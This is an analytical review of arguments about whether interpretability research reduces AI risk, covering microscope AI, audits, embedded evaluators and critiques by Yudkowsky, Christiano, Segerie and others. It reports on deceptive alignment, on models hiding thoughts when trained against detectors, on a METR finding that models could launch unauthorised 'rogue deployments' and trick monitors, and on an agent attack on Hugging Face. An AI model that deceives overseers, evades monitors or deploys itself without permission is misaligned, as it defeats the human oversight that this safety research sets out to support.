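Olah explained the idea with Google Translate. Its users get translations, which they have to take on trust if they don't speak the language. A microscope would instead give them the knowledge of language that the model uses to translate.

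For this to work, the model has to contain knowledge that people lack, researchers have to be able to find it with their tools, and people have to be able to learn it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. They searched its activations for directions that represented the ideas behind its plans. They kept only directions that contained information missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. Then they chose chess positions that illustrated each one.

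Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated above 2700. They first tried to solve a set of puzzles, and an answer counted as right only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Next they studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each concept had four puzzles per test, so three of the players had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16.

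| Grandmaster | Right before studying | Right after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the players went from 13 to 24 right answers out of 52. Some of AlphaZero's ideas went against what chess players learn. In one position it planned to advance a pawn even though this exposed its king, which a grandmaster called "not natural". After studying, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a more familiar one.

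The numbers are small, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. All four players followed the same procedure, so the study can't show whether positions chosen at random from AlphaZero's games would have taught them as much. This matters for microscope AI because interpretability only determined which positions the grandmasters studied. They never saw the directions themselves, only moves and calculations, which a chess engine can provide without anyone looking inside it.

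The study also illustrates why Olah thought microscopes would probably be uncompetitive. Some of the best players in the world worked through dozens of hard positions to learn three or four ideas, not all of which they absorbed, while anyone who just wants a good move can get one from the engine.

Olah thought microscopes might still be used if the machine learning field turned away from agents, or if the leading group of developers were far enough ahead to rely on microscopes for a while, perhaps until it had learned to align agents. Neither has happened. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from agents used inside AI companies.

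The idea is more promising in science, where understanding is often the goal. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that AI had become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that people often couldn't understand the patterns it found, and that interpretability had begun to help. Biologists can benefit from this whether or not anyone gives up agents, so it does little to support the original argument about risk.

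### Designing models deliberately

Olah put more hope in deliberate design, in which engineers would use their understanding of models to improve them. In 2019, engineers mostly tried many techniques and kept whatever scored best on standard tests.

Olah also expected a less direct benefit. If it became normal to understand models partly, people might become more concerned about the parts that nobody understood. Similarly, someone who has only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not realise that a bigger bridge is a reason to worry, but after watching an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would be alarmed to see one built without any analysis.

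This second benefit doesn't require interpretability to succeed completely, as Amodei's essay illustrates. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the company had found at most about 3% of them. Amodei used this partial success to argue for urgency, and called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work. But Anthropic has worked on interpretability since it began, so its chief executive's concern is weak evidence of attitudes in the rest of the field.

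Changing the field would also mean changing what it rewards. Machine learning researchers built careers on papers that set new records, so Olah founded *Distill* to give academic credit for explanations and visualisations. Olah also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study complicated networks that nobody had designed. Amodei also appealed to neuroscientists in 2025, and added a commercial reason to invest in interpretability. The law requires lenders to be able to explain some mortgage decisions, for example, so they can't make those decisions with models that nobody can explain. Anthropic would try to use interpretability to win business in such industries, and Amodei told competitors who disliked this to invest in interpretability too.

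The design of models had changed much less. In the same essay, Amodei repeated Olah's remark that developers grow AI systems more than they build them.

One commenter on Nanda's list thought that a better understanding of models would make things worse, because researchers could use it to run better experiments and remove whatever was holding their models back, so AI would become more capable sooner. Another commenter wanted anyone listing the benefits to explain why they would outweigh harms like this one.

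Olah agreed that interpretability probably speeds up capabilities, but was willing to bet that the benefit to alignment would outweigh this harm. Olah thought the main question was whether engineers who understand their models can design better ones than an automated search, such as a program that tries out many network layouts. If they can, AI advances faster, but the field also moves to deliberate design, which should help alignment a great deal. If they can't, interpretability has little effect on capabilities, and researchers can still use it for auditing.

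The weak point of this reply is that a company could use interpretability to fix one problem and then go back to trial and error, making AI more capable without changing how people design it. This has already happened on a small scale, as when researchers improved the chess network Leela's puzzle results by steering it rather than redesigning it. Other gains also help safety, such as the drop in false claims when Prasad and colleagues used probes as rewards.

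The automated alternative is also much stronger than in 2019. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a METR report on how Anthropic uses AI to significantly speed up model development. AI systems that design other models could also use interpretability tools, but people might not understand the results any better.

### Trust between rivals

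A developer may cut corners on safety because it fears that a less careful rival will get ahead. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* suggests that developers could more easily trust each other and cooperate if they could interpret each other's systems. Nanda's discussion group ranked this argument last, but one commenter who rated the list independently was much more interested in interpretability as a way to build trust. Shah doubted that a failed audit would lead to coordination, but he later gave more weight to the idea that audits could reassure rivals.

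The argument holds only if a developer opens its system to inspection, the inspectors can tell whether the system is safe, and the rival then responds by racing less.

Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to trust an AI system, and that interacting with it as a black box is both. People may well come to trust most software this way, but interaction alone would not reassure a rival worried about deceptive alignment.

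Developers have begun to give a third party access to their systems. For an exercise in early 2026, the four companies each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. This lets one group compare rival companies' models without any company revealing its secrets to a competitor.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", running without permission to pursue their own goals, but were still too bad at key steps to do meaningful damage. A tester working inside Anthropic found that models there had very broad permissions, that some computing jobs were not monitored, and that models could easily trick the monitors. Companies can fix such weaknesses without understanding a model's internals.

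### Inspection before release

Nanda also suggested that interpreting a model might become a normal part of due diligence before release, and that regulators could write better rules if somebody could audit models for alignment. Amodei expected a similar check, a "brain scan" for deception, power-seeking and other problems. Developers would treat the problems they found and scan the model again, as doctors do with patients. He thought such scans would probably be a key part of how Anthropic tested and released its most capable models.

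Even so, in 2025 Amodei argued against requiring such scans by law, because it wasn't clear what companies should have to do. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly.

By Amodei's own forecasts, it would be hard to have the scans ready in time. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035, but thought that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic also had the more ambitious goal of having interpretability reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. In December 2026, its interpretability team still did not consider its tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

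At least one company, Anthropic, now uses interpretability in safety testing before release, as in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. But Nanda believed that no release decision at Anthropic had depended on such work, and OpenAI's stated reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra were about its behaviour. So far, the norm is to include interpretability among the evidence, but a company can still release a model that nobody has interpreted.

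Testing just before release may also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company already uses internally. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

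### Access and understanding

In the autumn of 2026, leading developers started to give independent evaluators access to their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would get employee-like access, with company laptops, internal tools and permission to talk to employees. Under the announced terms, Anthropic could not veto their reports but could require them to leave out certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architectures. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

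Anthropic said it aimed for evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Even if this succeeds, the evaluators' understanding will be incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't fully understand its own models. Nobody there can read a model's weights the way an examiner can read a bank's accounts.

Evaluators with good access can also be unsure how to interpret the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reported that much of the evidence METR had seen could be interpreted in more than one way, and that researchers at METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. METR was assessing how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which doesn't require interpreting a model's internals. Anthropic had also redacted most of the evidence that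 METR found most informative, so outsiders could read METR's main conclusions but not check them.

Disputes over publication had started earlier. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. Such control is a particular problem for interpretability, because an evaluator might need to describe a model's architecture to explain a finding about its internals, and Anthropic can require METR to leave those details out.

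OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving four organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. The main purpose, according to OpenAI's terms as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but it would give a rival or regulator less assurance than an independent audit would.

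The other evaluators have much less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, before it can publish anything it learns from employees, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

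Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and OpenAI told NPR much the same. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it doesn't specify what this means in practice.

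These pledges and guidelines deal mostly with who may examine a model and what they may see. A rule requiring companies to interpret their models would also need a test that gives different auditors the same result. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The mixed results in AuditBench showed that interpretability doesn't yet have such a test for alignment.

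### Evidence for a slowdown

Nanda hoped that real examples of deceptive models would make it easier to coordinate a slowdown. In 2025, Amodei wrote that nobody could catch a model "red-handed" in the middle of a deceitful thought, so people had to judge the danger from theoretical arguments, which some found compelling and others laughable. He said this made it hard to win support for dealing with the risk, or even to know how serious it was.

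But Amodei also thought that interpretability might need a slowdown to succeed. He wanted the United States to restrict exports of AI chips to China, so that democracies would have a one- or two-year lead and could spend part of it making interpretability work before they built the most powerful systems. If both countries were ready to build those systems at the same time, he expected any slowdown to be essentially impossible. Researchers can't use interpretability to provide the evidence for a slowdown if they need the slowdown first to make their tools good enough.

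In 2026, the pressure for more caution came mainly from what people could observe without these tools. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents drew public attention to catastrophic risks. After the details came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators employee-like access. METR's November report on Anthropic led some people to call for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI. This supports Nanda's view that real examples persuade people better than theory. However, a deceptively aligned model might give no such warning before it did serious harm.

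## Objections to the programme as a whole

Some critics accepted that particular tools might work but doubted that interpretability would do much to prevent a catastrophe. Some thought finding a problem would not help anyone fix it in time, and others thought the same researchers could do more good elsewhere. Many of the replies depended on whether researchers should have to explain in advance how their work will be useful.

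### Seeing a problem without being able to fix it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published an essay in June 2022 on why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's revised version, makes nine points about interpretability. The first is that nobody knows what is going on inside large networks, and that a graph of where a transformer directs its attention doesn't show whether the system was planning to kill people.

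The next point applies even if the tools work. If researchers find that an AI still too weak to be dangerous is planning to kill people, they know not to run it, but they still don't know how to build a stronger system without such a plan. In Yudkowsky's example, DeepMind refuses to run the system and Facebook's AI lab destroys the world two years later. Shah made much the same objection to auditing, and preferred to use the tools during training. Yudkowsky thought this would fail too, because training a model against a detector of unaligned thoughts makes the remaining unaligned thoughts harder to detect as well as making its thoughts more aligned.

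Yudkowsky also doubted that people could judge a powerful system's plans even if they could read them. The system would consider options its overseers had not thought of, and its actions would affect a world they only partly understand. Elsewhere in the essay he compares this to showing thirteenth-century people the design of an air conditioner. They could study the whole design and still not see why it produces cold air, because it relies on physics they don't know.

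None of this is an argument for testing behaviour instead, because Yudkowsky expected a capable AI to be able to deceive its testers.

Soares, also at MIRI, raised a related worry in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), arguing that research proposals of the time neglected the "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities start to generalise very widely. Soares expected alignment to generalise less well, and thought the turn would probably break many of the system's earlier alignment properties. If so, an audit that found no problems before the turn would be poor evidence about the system afterwards.

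Replying to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepted much of the pessimism, including the point that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He also agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters. But he thought Yudkowsky often conflated this with the claim that developers can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano rejected.

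This is relevant to the example of DeepMind and Facebook. If researchers catch a weak model planning harm, they can also experiment on it, for instance by changing its training and checking whether the plan still forms. Another developer could still ignore their findings, but the researchers would have learned more than that one system was unsafe.

Christiano also objected to concluding from a flaw in a method that research on it won't help. Finding a problem with the obvious way to train against an interpretability tool doesn't show that nobody will ever do it safely, because later researchers can choose the details. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was much more open-minded about the ways a future AI might find to cause trouble than about the ways people might find to prevent it. He called Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and mostly ignorant of the state of the field,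 but agreed that the problem seemed hard and that many people were too optimistic.

Later experiments give both Yudkowsky and Christiano some support. Cundy and Gleave found that training against a lie detector can produce either evasion or honesty, and that developers have some control over which. But their models were far weaker than the ones Yudkowsky had in mind, and the experiments don't address his worry about plans that people can read but not understand. On that point Christiano could cite only experience in other fields, where checking research is usually much easier than producing it.

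Soares's prediction is even harder to test before it comes true. Christiano expected developers to keep training AI systems as the systems gradually became more capable, so that no alignment method would have to keep working through one huge jump from weak systems to strong ones. Which of them is right depends on how suddenly AI becomes powerful, and interpretability research alone can't settle that.

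### Whether understanding will come in time

Christiano had made a positive case for the field seven months before Yudkowsky's essay. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was asking for research proposals. Olah's *Interpretability* described the kind of work the funder wanted as progress towards reverse engineering networks, so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had anticipated.

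In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), Christiano said the simplest reason to do interpretability work was that it could give early warning of problems. With a reasonably complete account of a network's reasoning, people could tell if it was behaving well only because somebody was watching. Christiano conceded that a warning might not be enough to fix the problem, but thought it would at least be a start. Even partial understanding could help settle disputes about how models will behave in new situations.

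Christiano had already accepted much of Yudkowsky's point about detectors. He expected that if developers trained models not to appear to think certain thoughts, gradient descent would find ways to hide those thoughts, and he did not know whether any tool could ever withstand this. Interpretability still seemed very useful to him, because developers would still get the warning and many other uses would put less pressure on the tools.

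Researchers in 2021 could explain only tiny parts of networks, and did so by hand, but this did not worry Christiano. Christiano thought the bottleneck was that researchers almost never understood any part of a network well, so they should first get very good at explaining small parts. At worst, developers could later automate the exact steps that a person takes, probably efficiently enough to apply them to the largest models. Christiano said there would be reason to change course if researchers built up many examples of small circuits but the work got no easier and taught them nothing general.

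By that standard, progress has been mixed. In a review written around the end of 2024, Segerie thought the most interesting circuit found in a language model was still roughly the one that makes GPT-2 small prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word in certain sentences. Researchers have since traced circuits in a much larger commercial model. Newer tools also describe activations automatically, but their descriptions are far less exact than what Christiano had hoped to automate.

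The objection about time now looks strong against complete reverse engineering, which even Anthropic's interpretability team no longer treats as its main aim. It is weaker against probes, which developers can already run with little compute, and against Christiano's hope for a warning, which needs only partial understanding.

### What the same researchers could do instead

In 2023, Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, wrote a series of posts that judged interpretability by whether it produced tools that people use, as an engineer would. According to the summary in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, Casper found that practitioners rarely used interpretability tools in real applications. Casper also criticised the field for hand-picking its examples, studying toy problems, relying too much on human effort and failing to combine its techniques. Casper proposed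 comparing interpretability with rival methods on the same tasks and by the same standard.

Segerie, who built on this critique, thought the safety community did not do so. In 2023, researchers found text that reliably broke the safeguards of leading chatbots, without interpreting the models' internals. Segerie suspected that people in AI safety would have been far more excited if interpretability researchers had done the same thing. Another example of a method that didn't rely on interpretability was the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The filter compared a numerical summary of each image with those of a list of forbidden concepts, and blocked the image if it was too similar to any of them. The method was crude, but interpretability researchers had apparently not offered anything more convenient.

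Segerie's post went further than Casper's series. It criticised the listing of features, and much of the rest concerned two of the proposed uses of reverse engineering, predicting future systems and detecting deception.

Segerie complained that interpretability explained surprises after they had happened rather than predicting them. Researchers noticed grokking from a network's test results, and only then looked inside the network to explain it. People learned by looking at generated images that DALL-E 2 could not spell words correctly and that Imagen, another image generator, could two months later.

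Segerie used an argument of Hubinger's to question whether inspecting a model would reveal deception. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for seizing it, just as a factory cleaning robot does not need a plan for waking up in a jungle. An inspector looking for thoughts about deception would find none, but the model may still seize power if the opportunity comes. Segerie expected researchers to make more progress on deception by testing models with prompts, building deceptive models to study, and reading chains of thought.

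Segerie also argued that people would still be in danger if researchers solved interpretability completely, because AI could cause a catastrophe without deceiving anyone. With enough coordination, people would survive, but no level of interpretability would guarantee this. In the meantime, impressive results might make developers and governments feel safer than they were. Segerie's later review quotes Casper on a policy memo that dismissed AI safety advocates on the grounds that researchers had already solved mechanistic interpretability.

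Another worry was that the field attracted too many newcomers. At ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. Hackathons on the subject drew about three times as many participants as others run by the same organisation. Segerie thought interpretability's best use might be to attract people to AI safety, after which most of them should work on something else. Segerie wanted more technical work for AI governance, more benchmarks for dangerous abilities and more public outreach, and suggested asking what Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, would do. Hendrycks was producing newsletters, courses, benchmarks and policy recommendations rather than working on interpretability.

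Richard Ngo disagreed with most of the post but accepted that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. One of ARENA's organisers replied that the final projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, so they were weak evidence of where people would end up working.

Segerie objected that better understanding could also make AI more capable, and that a model trained against an interpretability tool might learn to trick it. Shah thought both objections applied to any technique for building aligned models, not only interpretability. If Segerie wanted a very long pause in AI development, Shah wrote, the post should have been against almost every theory of impact of *alignment*. Segerie later conceded that publishing useful interpretability research would probably not advance capabilities much, but still ranked coordination and governance above it.

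In the discussion of Segerie's post, a commenter, evidently Hubinger, agreed that detecting and discouraging deception with interpretability was very hard, but thought the alternatives were even harder. A model doesn't have to write out its deception in a form people can read, so overseers can't rely on finding it in the chain of thought.

Later evidence has favoured Segerie's view of what works today. The auditor who caught Anthropic's saboteurs in 2026 did it by reading transcripts, and METR also read transcripts when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. But Segerie's alternative also depended on a forecast that models would do their important reasoning in mostly readable text. Segerie gave this a chance of about 60%, while the person who proposed the hypothesis gave it 20%. Lindsey has since reported that newer models solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. If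 this continues, reading transcripts will become less reliable, and the case for looking inside models will be stronger.

In the later review, Segerie still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task with a practical purpose. The review does mention a possible exception. The company Sieve reported that sparse autoencoders steered a model better than other techniques on a commercial task, where prompts often exceeded 10,000 tokens and models tended to ignore instructions. Sieve's method hardly affected answers to unrelated prompts. The example is narrow, but it is the kind of comparison Casper had asked for.

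### Whether research has to justify itself in advance

Ngo objected mainly to Segerie's way of judging research. Nobody could have listed electricity's useful applications before understanding it, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought that people in alignment were too inclined to choose projects by reasoning backwards from the outcome they wanted, and that they should spend more time on questions that give useful feedback and a better understanding of how the world works. Interpretability seemed to Ngo the most promising way to reach a principled understanding of deep learning, and Ngo considered that reason enough to do it.

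Segerie replied that this would justify almost any research, and that somebody still had to examine each project's particular difficulties and weigh its benefits against its harms. Ngo did offer some criteria, writing that promising fields have deep problems, fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from reality. Ngo thought interpretability had all three.

Another commenter accepted the goal of understanding deep learning but suggested that researchers work directly on a mathematical theory and use interpretability to find where it failed. If a theory explained 80% of a model's behaviour, for example, they could study the remaining 20%. Ngo doubted that such theories could connect networks to the real world, and thought interpretability had already uncovered fundamental phenomena such as superposition. Someone else gave the example of a network trained only on sequences of moves in the board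 game Othello, which turned out to contain a model of the game. Most theories of deep learning would not have led anyone to expect this.

The comparison with electricity is subject to survivorship bias. People remember Galileo because astronomy succeeded, but many fascinating lines of research led nowhere. Ngo's argument shows that lacking a theory of impact is not a good reason to stop, but it doesn't establish how many researchers a field should have or how long they should wait for results.

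Shah took a more practical view and saw interpretability at Google DeepMind mainly as a bet on creating new "affordances", or new things researchers can do with a model and then build on. For instance, a tool might automatically identify what a model is thinking about as it answers. Two AI systems in a debate could then criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments. Another tool might find the consideration that a model's answer depends on, which would help testers construct situations where the model goes wrong. After an alarming incident, investigators could use the same tool to check whether the model had been deceptive or had lacked a relevant fact.

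Shah wanted projects to push the limits of the field, but he did not plan each one by working backwards from these uses, because he thought it very hard to predict what several more years of work would make possible. He had become less enthusiastic about explaining another small circuit by hand with familiar methods. He also liked applying interpretability to practical tasks, even where another method might currently do better, because researchers who don't understand what is going on will fail at the task, which makes it harder for them to fool themselves.

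### How much of a model researchers must explain

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that mechanistic interpretability would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful at all. In a comment on Segerie's post, Greenblatt wrote that researchers would nearly always have to be able to explain a randomly chosen part of a model well. By "well", Greenblatt meant that a model built from the explanations would perform as if it had been trained with 90% of the original's training compute.

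The explanations would also be long. Greenblatt guessed that using human concepts might make them up to 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that would still be at least 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages. One person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 800 days. A team could read that much, so the difficulty is in producing the explanations and working out what they jointly imply.

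In December 2023 Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, debated whether such a high standard was necessary. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, took Greenblatt's side. Their argument concerns a common way of scoring explanations. Researchers replace part of a model with their explanation of it, and measure how much of the lost performance this recovers:

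$$\text{share explained} = \frac{L_0 - L_e}{L_0 - L_m}$$

Here $L_m$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_0$ is the loss with a crude substitute such as the part's average output, and $L_e$ is the loss with the explanation in place. With invented numbers, suppose that a strong model has a loss of 2.0 and that the crude substitute raises it to 7.0. A much weaker model with a loss of 3.0 would score

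$$\frac{7.0 - 3.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 80\%$$

An explanation that scored 80% might therefore cover only what the weaker model could already do, such as basic grammar, and nothing that makes the strong model dangerous. A close predecessor with a loss of 2.1 would score 98%. The sceptics estimated that roughly the same was true of real models, and that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would perform only at the level of GPT-3.5. They thought an explanation would need to score around 99%.

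Existing explanations scored far lower. When researchers removed the curve detectors from InceptionV1, its accuracy fell by 3.3%, and the hand-built version recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Christiano had called this the right kind of test in 2021, but warned that removing neurons might do so much damage that even a crude replacement would recover half. Greenblatt guessed that recovering half corresponded to capturing well under 10% of what the curve detectors had learned, because the last improvements take far more training than the first. The best example anyone offered in the 2023 debate was an explanation of an attention head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating certain words. It accounted for 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version accounted for 30–40%.

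Nanda found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but was not convinced that researchers needed to reach 99%. He suspected that models were large collections of simple heuristics that interact in messy ways, which would put 99% out of reach, and said he would be notably less optimistic if researchers did need it. He also argued that GPT-4 got certain crucial things right that GPT-3.5 got wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere, and that researchers could study those things. For example, if GPT-4 solved 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solved 20%, an explanation good enough to solve 40% would cover two thirds of the difference. The sceptics agreed that this would be impressive, but expected it to be about as hard as reaching 98% on ordinary text.

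They also doubted that a very good explanation could rule out deception in a model. Even if the research went well, they did not expect it to reduce the odds of deceptive alignment by more than a factor of ten, for example from 10% to about 1%. This would be very valuable for most purposes, but perhaps not for a system that could cause a catastrophe. They thought it could be much easier to find strong evidence that a model *was* deceptive.

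John Wentworth suggested a standard between these two positions. Researchers could look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some other part of the network. They would not have to know how the variables do this, but they could rule out the influence of everything else. Shah answered that researchers looking for circuits were already trying to do this, but couldn't find small sets that accounted for anything close to 99%.

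Although their numbers differed, the two sides agreed that not every project needed a careful theory of impact. Greenblatt's side thought that some people should be free to ignore the question, but wanted a field to have either a clear argument that it would eventually be useful or a practical task on which its methods were measurably improving. They suggested that a good first task would be predicting which innocent-looking requests a chatbot would refuse.

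Nanda's team has since moved towards this view, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. A stricter test is whether the tools' findings change anyone's decisions. By that test, interpretability has so far achieved little in the release of new models. It has done better in training, where developers can choose between penalties by comparing the resulting models.

A field that accepted only this test might neglect basic problems whose solutions would take years to affect any decision. Shah favoured practical tasks but had some sympathy with colleagues who thought that solving superposition would rarely be the quickest way to improve on such a task. Experiments can show whether a method helps now, but researchers still have to judge how much effort to spend on methods that don't help yet.
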